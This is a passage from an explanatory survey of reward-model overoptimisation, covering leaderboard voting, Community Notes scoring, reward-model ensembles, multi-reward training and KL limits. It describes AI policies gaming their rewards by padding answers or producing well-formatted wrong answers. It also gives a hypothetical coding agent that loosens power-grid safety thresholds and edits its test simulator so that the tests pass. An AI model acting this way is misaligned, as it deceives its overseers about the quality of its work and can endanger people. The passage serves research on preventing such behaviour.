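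Style control may also overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression cannot separate the effect of the length on votes from the effect of the reasoning. LMSYS hoped to settle this with randomised trials. Even a perfect correction for style would not remove votes for wrong answers that sound convincing.

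### The leaderboard's rules in 2026

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions privately and see the results first. If a company releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on Arena, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules address lucky scores and the substitution in the Maverick case, but they don't include the main change Singh and colleagues asked for, publishing the score of every version tested.

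Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records frequent smaller repairs. Arena now filters out users with anomalous voting patterns, as well as conversations in which someone tries to find out which model is answering. In May 2026 it began counting votes from contests that start in the middle of an ordinary chat, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

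In June 2026 Arena also launched a leaderboard for AI agents that relies on users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt. One of its measures, steerability, originally recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while one that got everything right earned none. Arena changed the formula in September.

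### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets users of X write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A plain average would favour whichever political side had more raters, so X uses a different aggregate. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give its core formula, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

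rating = μ + h(u) + i(n) + f(u) × g(n)

- μ is a baseline shared by all ratings.
- h(u) is the rater's general tendency to call notes helpful.
- i(n), the note intercept, is how helpful the note seems after allowing for everything else.
- f(u) is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and g(n) is the note's position on the same scale. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

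The algorithm fits all these numbers together by minimising the squared error of its predictions, plus a penalty on large values of h, i, f and g. Its input doesn't include which side a rater is on, so the viewpoint scale is whatever single dimension best accounts for disagreements among raters, which is often politics. X shows a note publicly if its intercept is at least 0.4.

Suppose that 80 raters have f = 1 and 20 have f = −1, μ is 0.2, and every h is zero. To keep the sums simple, we ignore the penalty and assume that raters choose only "helpful" or "not helpful".

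| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful by the 80 | 95% | 70% |
| Rated helpful by the 20 | 5% | 70% |
| Rated helpful overall | 77% | 70% |
| Note's position, g | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note intercept, i | 0.30 | 0.50 |

For Note A, the formula must give 0.2 + i + g = 0.95 for the large group and 0.2 + i − g = 0.05 for the small one. Adding the two equations gives i = 0.30. Note A is more popular, but in the fit most of its support comes from the raters' viewpoint, so X would publish only Note B.

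### Is agreement harder to exploit than an average?

In this example the intercept is the average of the two groups' approval rates, minus 0.2, so each group counts for half, whatever its size. If everyone in the group of 80 approved of a note and no one in the group of 20 did, its intercept would be only 0.30, so a writer cannot get a note published by pleasing the majority alone. With a plain average of all ratings, pleasing the majority would be the easiest way to get a note published.

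But each rater in the smaller group has four times the influence of one in the larger group. Suppose six accounts build up a record of voting with the minority and then rate Note A as helpful. The minority's approval rises from 1 in 20 to 7 in 26, or 27%, and if nothing else changes, the note's intercept rises to 0.41, high enough for X to publish it. The same six votes would move a plain average only from 77% to 78%. Cross-viewpoint scoring is therefore harder for a majority to exploit than a plain average, but easier for a small group that can pass as the minority. The real algorithm has further safeguards, but *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites research suggesting that it may be vulnerable to manipulation.

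It also does not protect against errors that both sides make. A note that 70% of each group finds convincing gets an intercept of 0.50 whether or not the note is true.

### Raters who conform

The score depends on minority raters saying what they think, but since September 2022 X's Rating Impact feature has given them an incentive not to. It raises contributors' standing when their ratings agree with a note's eventual status and lowers it when they disagree. New contributors need a minimum standing before they can write notes.

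Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed raters' positions before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between the rating a user gave a note and how well the note's viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

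This looks like conformity, but X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. Elon Musk took over the company that October, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues note that it then gave many more people access to the programme. Newcomers could have shifted the whole scale. Alimohammadi and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing existing users with new ones, and found a larger shift among existing users. They describe the evidence as observational, and it doesn't rule out that people's opinions changed.

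Conformity could seriously distort this kind of score. If four more of the 20 minority raters called Note A helpful because they expected it to win, its intercept would reach 0.40. The algorithm would then treat a one-sided note as if both sides supported it, and the raters' standing would improve because they predicted the result.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from the formula, whether or not they agree with the majority. In tests on past data, this reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%. This weighting removes the direct reward for conforming, but someone who always votes along party lines is also very predictable and would presumably gain influence.

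### Notes written to raise the score

People who write Community Notes can learn what gets published, but only slowly. A language model can write a hundred versions in a minute, and a second model can predict how each would score. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Supernotes* to combine several unpublished notes on a post into one that more people would accept. In one example, the Supernote combined a note saying that President Biden had no power to cancel medical debt with another saying that his administration planned to remove such debt from credit reports.

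For each post, GPT-4o mini wrote 100 candidates from different selections of the existing notes. The system discarded any that were opinionated or too long, or that contained new or broken links. For each remaining candidate, a neural network trained on 2.1 million real ratings predicted how each member of a random jury of raters would respond, given the text and the rater's values of f and h. The system put these predictions through the Community Notes formula and chose the candidate with the highest intercept. This is in effect best-of-100 selection against a reward model for cross-viewpoint approval.

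Forty-two people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the Supernote 75% of the time. In a smaller follow-up, people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time, so the selection helped as well as the rewriting.

The Supernotes' predicted scores were too high. The team used only posts where the Supernote's predicted intercept was above 0.4, but the average from real raters was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes. Some shortfall is normal when a system picks the highest of many noisy predictions. Each Supernote also had only about five real ratings, and the formula's penalty pulls scores based on so few ratings towards zero. Participants said that Supernotes had better sources and gave more important context, but nobody independently checked whether the notes were accurate.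 The system did not check whether the linked pages supported the claims, and De and colleagues leave that check to future work.

Training the writer on the score would optimise for it more strongly than selecting among the writer's drafts. Researchers proposed in 2025 to train note writers on community feedback, and warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which the writer learns to produce misleading notes that people still find helpful. Cross-viewpoint scoring would not prevent this. Partisan notes score poorly under it, so a well-trained writer would learn a neutral tone and confident sourcing, which appeal to both sides whether or not the note is right.

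### AI-written notes on X

X has let outside developers' AI systems submit notes since 2025. In February 2026 it added collaborative notes, which its own model, Grok, drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compared the three kinds of note over the same period.

| Type of note | Reached helpful status | Median number of raters |
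|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| Written by people | 9.0% | 23 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

AI-written notes did best despite having about half as many raters as human-written notes. They may be better, they may appeal more to raters, or AI writers may choose easier posts. The low figure for collaborative notes is probably weak evidence of their quality, because they had so few raters and 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other kind of note.

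The revisions hint at what raises the score. De, Slaughter and colleagues examined 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. Adopting a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim was associated with a rise of 0.085 in the intercept, and adopting one about formatting with a rise of 0.081. Whether a suggestion included a link or was otherwise verifiable made no significant difference. The sample is small and the comparison is observational, but a measure of accuracy should respond more to evidence than to formatting.

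### Does the score track accuracy?

The best direct evidence is a study, cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 Community Notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. The study covers only one topic, and note writers could draw on a great deal of published fact-checking about it. The figure also doesn't show how much the scoring contributed, since that would require knowing how many of the rejected notes were accurate.

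So far, the more obvious drawback of requiring agreement is that most notes are not shown. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that, of the notes written since January 2024, 9.4% have reached helpful status and 87.1% are still waiting for more ratings. They also cite findings that claims that take more effort to refute are less likely to be rated, and that the system may work less well on polarising topics. An accurate note on a divisive subject can fail to reach helpful status only because one side dislikes it.

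The 97% is also weak evidence about notes that a model has optimised for approval. When people write notes, accuracy and broad appeal may go together because most writers are trying to inform. That link could weaken when a model writes for the score, just as length stopped indicating informative answers once policies learned to pad. Neither study of AI notes measured accuracy. X could test for this by having experts check random samples of human and AI notes with the same intercept. If the AI notes were wrong more often, the models would have learned to raise the score in ways that don't depend on accuracy.

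## Ensembles of reward models

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and favour outputs that all of them score highly. Community Notes similarly shows a note only if raters with opposing views find it helpful. If one reward model has learned to overrate apologies and the others have not, a policy gains less by apologising than it would with that model alone.

### Ways to combine the scores

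Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt, and one of the five greatly overrates padding:

| | Plain answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| The five scores | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 3.0 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.60 | 0.13 |

The mean ranks the padded answer higher because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The other three rules rank the plain answer higher. Under the minimum, an output scores too high only if every member overrates it. But one mistakenly low score can also make a good output lose. If one model had wrongly scored the plain answer at 0, the padded answer would have won. Subtracting a multiple of the variance lowers the scores of outputs on which the members disagree, and the developer has to choose the multiple. The minimum and the variance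 penalty are both forms of pessimism, which a developer can also apply with a single reward model. A developer can also average the models' weights instead of their scores, which leaves only one model to run.

Most of these rules need the members to share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't provide. If one member added ten to its scores for both answers above, the mean would still rank them the same way, but that member would no longer affect the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

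### A first test with simulated raters

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment to test ensembles. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. They then trained five proxies on the same data, most often with 44 million parameters each. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

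Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The gold reward never fell with the minimum or the variance penalty, and it fell with the mean only when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it until the team added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

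When the policy optimised the members' mean score with noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, so the policy was moving towards outputs that some members overrated and others didn't. With a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. Most of the benefit came from the first four members, and a fifth made little difference.

This success may come partly from the team's choice to flip labels at random. Real raters often err in the same direction, for example by rewarding a confident tone. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the experiment also can't detect any bias that the gold model shares with people.

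### Members that differ from the start

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human ratings and asked how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined which part of the pretraining data each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

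The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining chose the same one 57% of the time, compared with only 40% for two with different pretraining. Models also scored the chosen summaries higher when they shared pretraining with the model that chose them, so they shared some of its errors.

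The team then compared single models with ensembles of five, using the mean score. The table shows results for summaries. The win rates are for 3-billion-parameter reward models against the reference policy. The other columns give the average score from a larger reward model after reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty tested.

| Optimised against | Win rate, best-of-64 | Score, 3 billion | Score, 770 million | Score, 220 million |
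|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 1.73 | 1.43 | −1.78 |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 2.36 | 1.56 | −1.31 |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 2.37 | 2.04 | −0.82 |

Pretraining the reward models differently helped in every column, though hardly at all for reinforcement learning against the largest models. It did not always prevent overoptimisation. All three policies in the last column scored about −0.4 with a KL penalty ten times as strong, so weakening the penalty made the policy worse even with the more varied ensemble.

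These figures may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same ratings as the ensembles. The team found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those ratings.

The choice of rule mattered much less than in Coste and colleagues' experiment. For the varied ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons and the minimum won 88.3%. With the smallest models, the cautious rules did slightly better. Coste and colleagues had used even smaller reward models, noisier labels and far more draws, so cautious rules probably help most when the members are weak and the optimisation is strong.

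### Exploits that every member accepts

Averaging reward models works best when they err in opposite directions. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) gives an example from models that fill in missing parts of images. The reward model HPSv2 favoured bright lighting, busy compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore tended to favour the opposite. Training on an ensemble's combined preferences produced images between these extremes and gave the best results overall.

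Language reward models often lean the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues looked at how policies had changed after reinforcement learning, and found several habits that the ensemble encouraged as much as its members did:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the rating data were lists, but the share rose to roughly half for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
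- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and vague, and left out numbers. A summary with fewer details has fewer details to get wrong.

The bias involving lists is the most troubling for a developer who hopes to remove such biases from the data. Raters had preferred and rejected lists about equally often, so balancing the comparisons would not have removed it. The bias appeared only when the reward models scored answers unlike those in their training data.

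Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by arguing that ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, where the data conflict. Far from the data, the members can all extrapolate the same pattern in the same way. Strong optimisation moves the policy into that region, where the members agree on the wrong scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when language models judged solutions to school maths problems. Several judges gave a smoother reward than one, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with a single judge.

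### How much correlated members help

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose that each of J reward models makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is J variances of σ² plus J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

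With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the ensemble's mean is σ² × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6σ². With five independent members, it would be 0.2σ². The ensemble therefore has an effective size of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, meaning it reduces variance only as much as 1.7 independent members would.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this to best-of-n. Suppose the developer draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. The score can overstate that answer's quality by at most the largest of the K errors. Let v be the variance of the mean error, and suppose that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The average of the largest error is then at most log K/t + tv/2 for any positive t, by the same argument that limited the gain from a KL budget. The best choice of t gives

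average overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × log K)

For K = 1,000, log K is 6.9, and the bound takes these values:

| Members | Correlation of errors | Effective size | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 3.7σ |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.7σ |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.9σ |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6σ |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding 95 more members achieves less than adding the first four did, and the effective size can never exceed two. Finding members whose errors are less alike helps much more. A developer could also get the 2.9σ bound from a single reward model by drawing 63 answers instead of 1,000, though this would give up some of the real improvement that comes from choosing among more answers.

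These upper bounds are slightly loose. The largest of 1,000 independent normal errors averages about 3.2σ, while the bound is 3.7σ. But if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the overstatement can exceed the bound.

The errors of real models can be about as strongly correlated as in the example. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the errors of nine language models acting as judges. Their average correlation was 0.39, which gives an effective size of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. According to Afrin and Shihab, the nine were leading models from seven different families, so using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

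### Why agreement proves little

A developer can use disagreement between members to detect exploits of errors that only some members make, such as those that raised the variance in Coste and colleagues' experiment, but not exploits of errors that all members share.

Afrin and Shihab split each member's error into a part shared by all members and a part specific to that member. Averaging reduces only the specific part, which is also the only part that makes members disagree. If each of five members has an error variance of 1 and half of it is shared, the mean error has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and the expected variance between members' scores is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If nine-tenths is shared, the mean error has a variance of 0.92, but the expected variance between scores is only 0.08. The members disagree far less in the second case, even though their average score is less accurate.

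Better analysis of the scores cannot solve this problem. Suppose all five models score apologetic answers 0.3 higher than plain ones. The apologetic answers may really be 0.3 better, or all five models may overrate them by 0.3, and the scores would be the same in either case. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged.

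Shared errors also limit an encouraging result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that when a developer optimises a policy against the average of n reward models, the policy's true reward approaches what optimising the true reward itself would give as n grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models would halve it. But the proof assumes that the reward models are right on average about every answer, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work. If reward models tend to overrate apologies, averaging more of them won't remove that bias.

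The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct or fresh human ratings of the optimised policy's outputs. New ratings can expose an error that all the reward models share, unless the raters share it too. They would also miss hidden context, which an ensemble trained on pooled ratings lacks just as a single model does.

The outside check has its own errors. If it rates an answer too low by chance, every member of the ensemble appears to have overrated that answer, so the check's noise looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks can solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The developer estimates the ensemble's error with each check separately and takes the covariance of the two estimates, in which the noise cancels on average. In a simulation where the true variance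 was 0.625, this method came within 0.002 of that value however noisy the checks were.

Good checks are hard to find for open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families as checks, and the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

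### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose final answers a program can check. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. They compared all 31 possible ensembles of the five reward models on 120 test problems.

Single reward models picked a correct solution for about 7% of problems on average. Averaging the scores of all five models raised this to 10%, an improvement of 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). A perfect judge would have reached 37%, because the other problems had no correct solution to pick. Taking the minimum score, penalising uncertainty and two more elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the mean, within the margin of error.

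Ensembles reduced overstatement of answer quality more than they improved the choice of answer. In an earlier test with two small writing models, moving from one reward model to four cut the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but cut the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one by only 10% and 16%. The ensemble of four had an effective size of about 1.5 models.

The maths test is weak evidence about stronger models, because the small model solved only 3% of problems per attempt. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the maths data to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

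### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of a single model to score each answer. This matters because reinforcement learning scores a great many answers. Ensembles whose members are pretrained separately take much more computation to build, since they need several pretraining runs instead of one.

An ensemble needs less compute if its members share most of the network. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three separate final layers, or heads, each giving its own score. Adding more heads takes very little extra compute. In a long reinforcement learning run with an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model reduced this overoptimisation. But the heads share everything except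 the last layer, so they are likely to share most of their errors.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and the exact starting checkpoint, then average each weight across the models. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have weights close enough together that the averaged model is usually at least as accurate as the individual models, even though a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. This does not hold for models trained from scratch.

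In a summarisation test, a policy trained against a reward model whose weights were averaged from several models beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the language model that had supplied the preference labels. Averaging up to ten models raised peak quality and delayed the later decline in quality, but did not prevent it.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging reward models' weights handles wrong labels better than averaging their scores. Each training run memorises wrong labels in its own way, and averaging the weights keeps mainly what the runs have in common. A preference for long answers that all the runs share would presumably survive too. The method also requires common pretraining, so it can't combine separately pretrained models, the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

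In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create variety inside one model by copying some of its layers to make eight "experts". One is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each piece of text. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into a single ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the versions that used four or six routed experts at a time generally reached a higher gold reward than ensembles of four separate models or WARM with three.

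The gold reward still declined after its peak, and the result was sensitive to the weight given to the always-active expert. At the lowest weight tested, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell. Fu and Xue's gold model was also trained on the same ratings as the models it evaluated, so the experiment could easily miss errors that came from those ratings.

### Adding up scores for different qualities

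Developers also combine scores that measure different things. They might train a maths model on a weighted sum of one score for a correct answer, one for the right format and one for keeping to a length limit. The weights set the rate at which the policy can trade accuracy against format. Unlike these scores, the members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, so averaging them can cancel errors.

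Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that this can go wrong even when every score is accurate. They trained a model on the sum of those three maths scores, each between 0 and 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which score two points out of three. Format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, and once most answers were wrong in this way, training had few correct ones to reinforce.

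Their remedy recalculates the weights during training. It gives more weight to any quality that lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of maths problems:

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
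| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the failure as a trap that keeps the policy from reaching a better balance. Results from one version of DRBO, an earlier method for adjusting the weights, support this. With Qwen3-4B, it reached an average of 80.7 across the three scores and an accuracy of 51.2, both higher than with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues' method raised accuracy further, but its average was lower than with equal weights, so for this model it partly traded format and length for accuracy. That is probably a good trade, since accuracy matters more than format or length. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, their method raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 and the average from 70.5 to 71.0.

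Giving the most important quality a larger fixed weight can make that quality worse. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. When correct syntax made up 60% of the reward, a Llama model's syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a different reward design. The Llama model settled into a narrow range of outputs, most of which broke the rules. The same weighting partly worked for a Qwen model. A developer who changes the weights therefore needs to track each quality separately during training, because the total reward can rise while the quality with the largest weight gets worse.

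## Limits on how far the model may move

Instead of correcting the reward model, a developer can stop the policy from moving far from the reference policy. The usual KL penalty does this, and so does ending training early. The argument for such limits has three premises:

1. The reward model is reliable on outputs like those in its training data.
2. The reference policy produces outputs like those.
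3. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy also produces outputs like those.

If all three are true, a small move that raises the proxy reward should usually raise the true reward too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the main purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the damage from reward errors in this way.

### Testing the premises

Even near their training data, reward models are reliable only on average, and they score some very ordinary outputs wrongly. In the earlier sycophancy example, the reference policy agreed with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters slightly preferred agreement. A policy that always agreed would be log 5, or 1.6 nats, from the reference policy, which is closer than best-of-16.

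Whether the reference policy's outputs resemble the score's training data depends on where the developer got the comparisons. In the example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all the comparisons involved an answer that the reference policy never wrote, and a KL limit then kept the policy close to outputs whose scores were wrong. A developer can avoid this by collecting ratings of the reference policy's outputs, but has to collect new ratings whenever the reference policy changes.

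The claim about KL divergence is the weakest of the three. Because KL divergence is an average of logarithms, a policy can produce a few very strange outputs at little cost. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain text once in a billion attempts. A new policy writes it once in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

0.01 × log(10⁷) + 0.99 × log(0.99) = 0.15 nats

even though the text has become ten million times as likely. How much this matters depends on how badly the reward model can overrate such a text.

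### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

Suppose an output's error exceeds t with probability t⁻², for every t above 1. Errors above one million then occur once in 10¹² outputs, and their average size is two million. Now take a policy that produces such outputs with probability 0.001 and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its average error rises by

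0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000

and its divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) = 0.02 nats

A policy that has a 0.0001 probability of producing an output with an error above one billion gains more proxy reward (about 200,000) with a smaller KL divergence (0.003 nats). If outputs with such large errors are of average quality, true reward doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart" because optimisation greatly raises the proxy reward without improving true reward, although the result is no worse than the reference policy.

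Increasing the penalty per nat doesn't help. At β = 100, far above the values in the runs described earlier, the first policy would incur a penalty of 2 and gain 2,000. Capping the score is more effective. If no output could score above 10, a policy could gain very little by producing strange outputs once in a thousand attempts. But a cap can be a mistake where true rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no added incentive to avoid huge losses if they counted the same as moderate ones.

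The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to produce a different policy, with a large divergence and possibly high true reward. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hit a target divergence. Once extreme errors supply most of the score, making them more extreme raises the score more than improving the other answers does. Reinforcement learning also can't reward an output until the policy samples it, which is an obstacle if the output occurs once in 10¹² attempts.

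### Light tails

If errors are light-tailed, a small divergence can raise the average error only slightly. For normally distributed errors, the square-root bound implies that a divergence of 0.02 nats raises the average error by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average true quality grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty.

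Selecting for higher scores can fail to raise quality when the scoring error is not independent of true quality, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and scores are exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, which carry normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. An answer with a true quality of 8 is far rarer than a middling answer with an error of 7, so nearly all the extreme scores belong to middling answers, and selecting for ever higher scores leaves quality in the middling range.

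To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would move 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. By comparison, moving 0.02 nats was enough to gain 2,000 in the heavy-tailed example.

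This is fairly good evidence that these two reward models don't have the heavy-tailed problem, though any search can cover only a tiny share of possible texts. So heavy tails probably don't explain why quality falls in experiments like those of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors there depended on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse.

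### Very capable agents

The argument for staying close is stronger if leaving the neighbourhood is disastrous. Marklund and colleagues study when it would be. In their model, a designer has a true reward for each possible outcome, and an agent with full knowledge of its environment maximises a fixed proxy. They compare two levels of performance:

- The best that a policy can do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with a randomly initialised network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
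- The best that an agent can do by fully optimising a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit a random function of its camera images.

They assume that the second is much worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the two. Let s be that threshold, let v be the value of optimising an unrelated reward (plus half its standard deviation), and let p be the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

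(1/p) × [s × log₂(s/v) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − v))]

With s = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply 2.3 million bits. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to cover many contingencies rather than identify one good outcome.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could rule out either trick after seeing it, but could not rule out every possible trick in advance.

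The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, which is false for human preferences. A second version allows for generalisation by grouping outcomes with equal rewards, and p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If instead a group contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, p would be 63%, and the requirement would drop from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

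It is also hard to say how much information a real reward model contains, because each comparison supplies at most one bit, but reward models start from language models trained on a great deal of text about what people want. The theoretical model assumes full optimisation of a fixed reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent acts, and leave open whether their result applies to a language model whose weights are fixed after training.

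Their result in favour of limits is modest. Some proxy and some KL penalty together beat the uninformed policy, however little information the designer can supply. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the penalty should be, or that a proxy the developer already has will work.

### Stopping early

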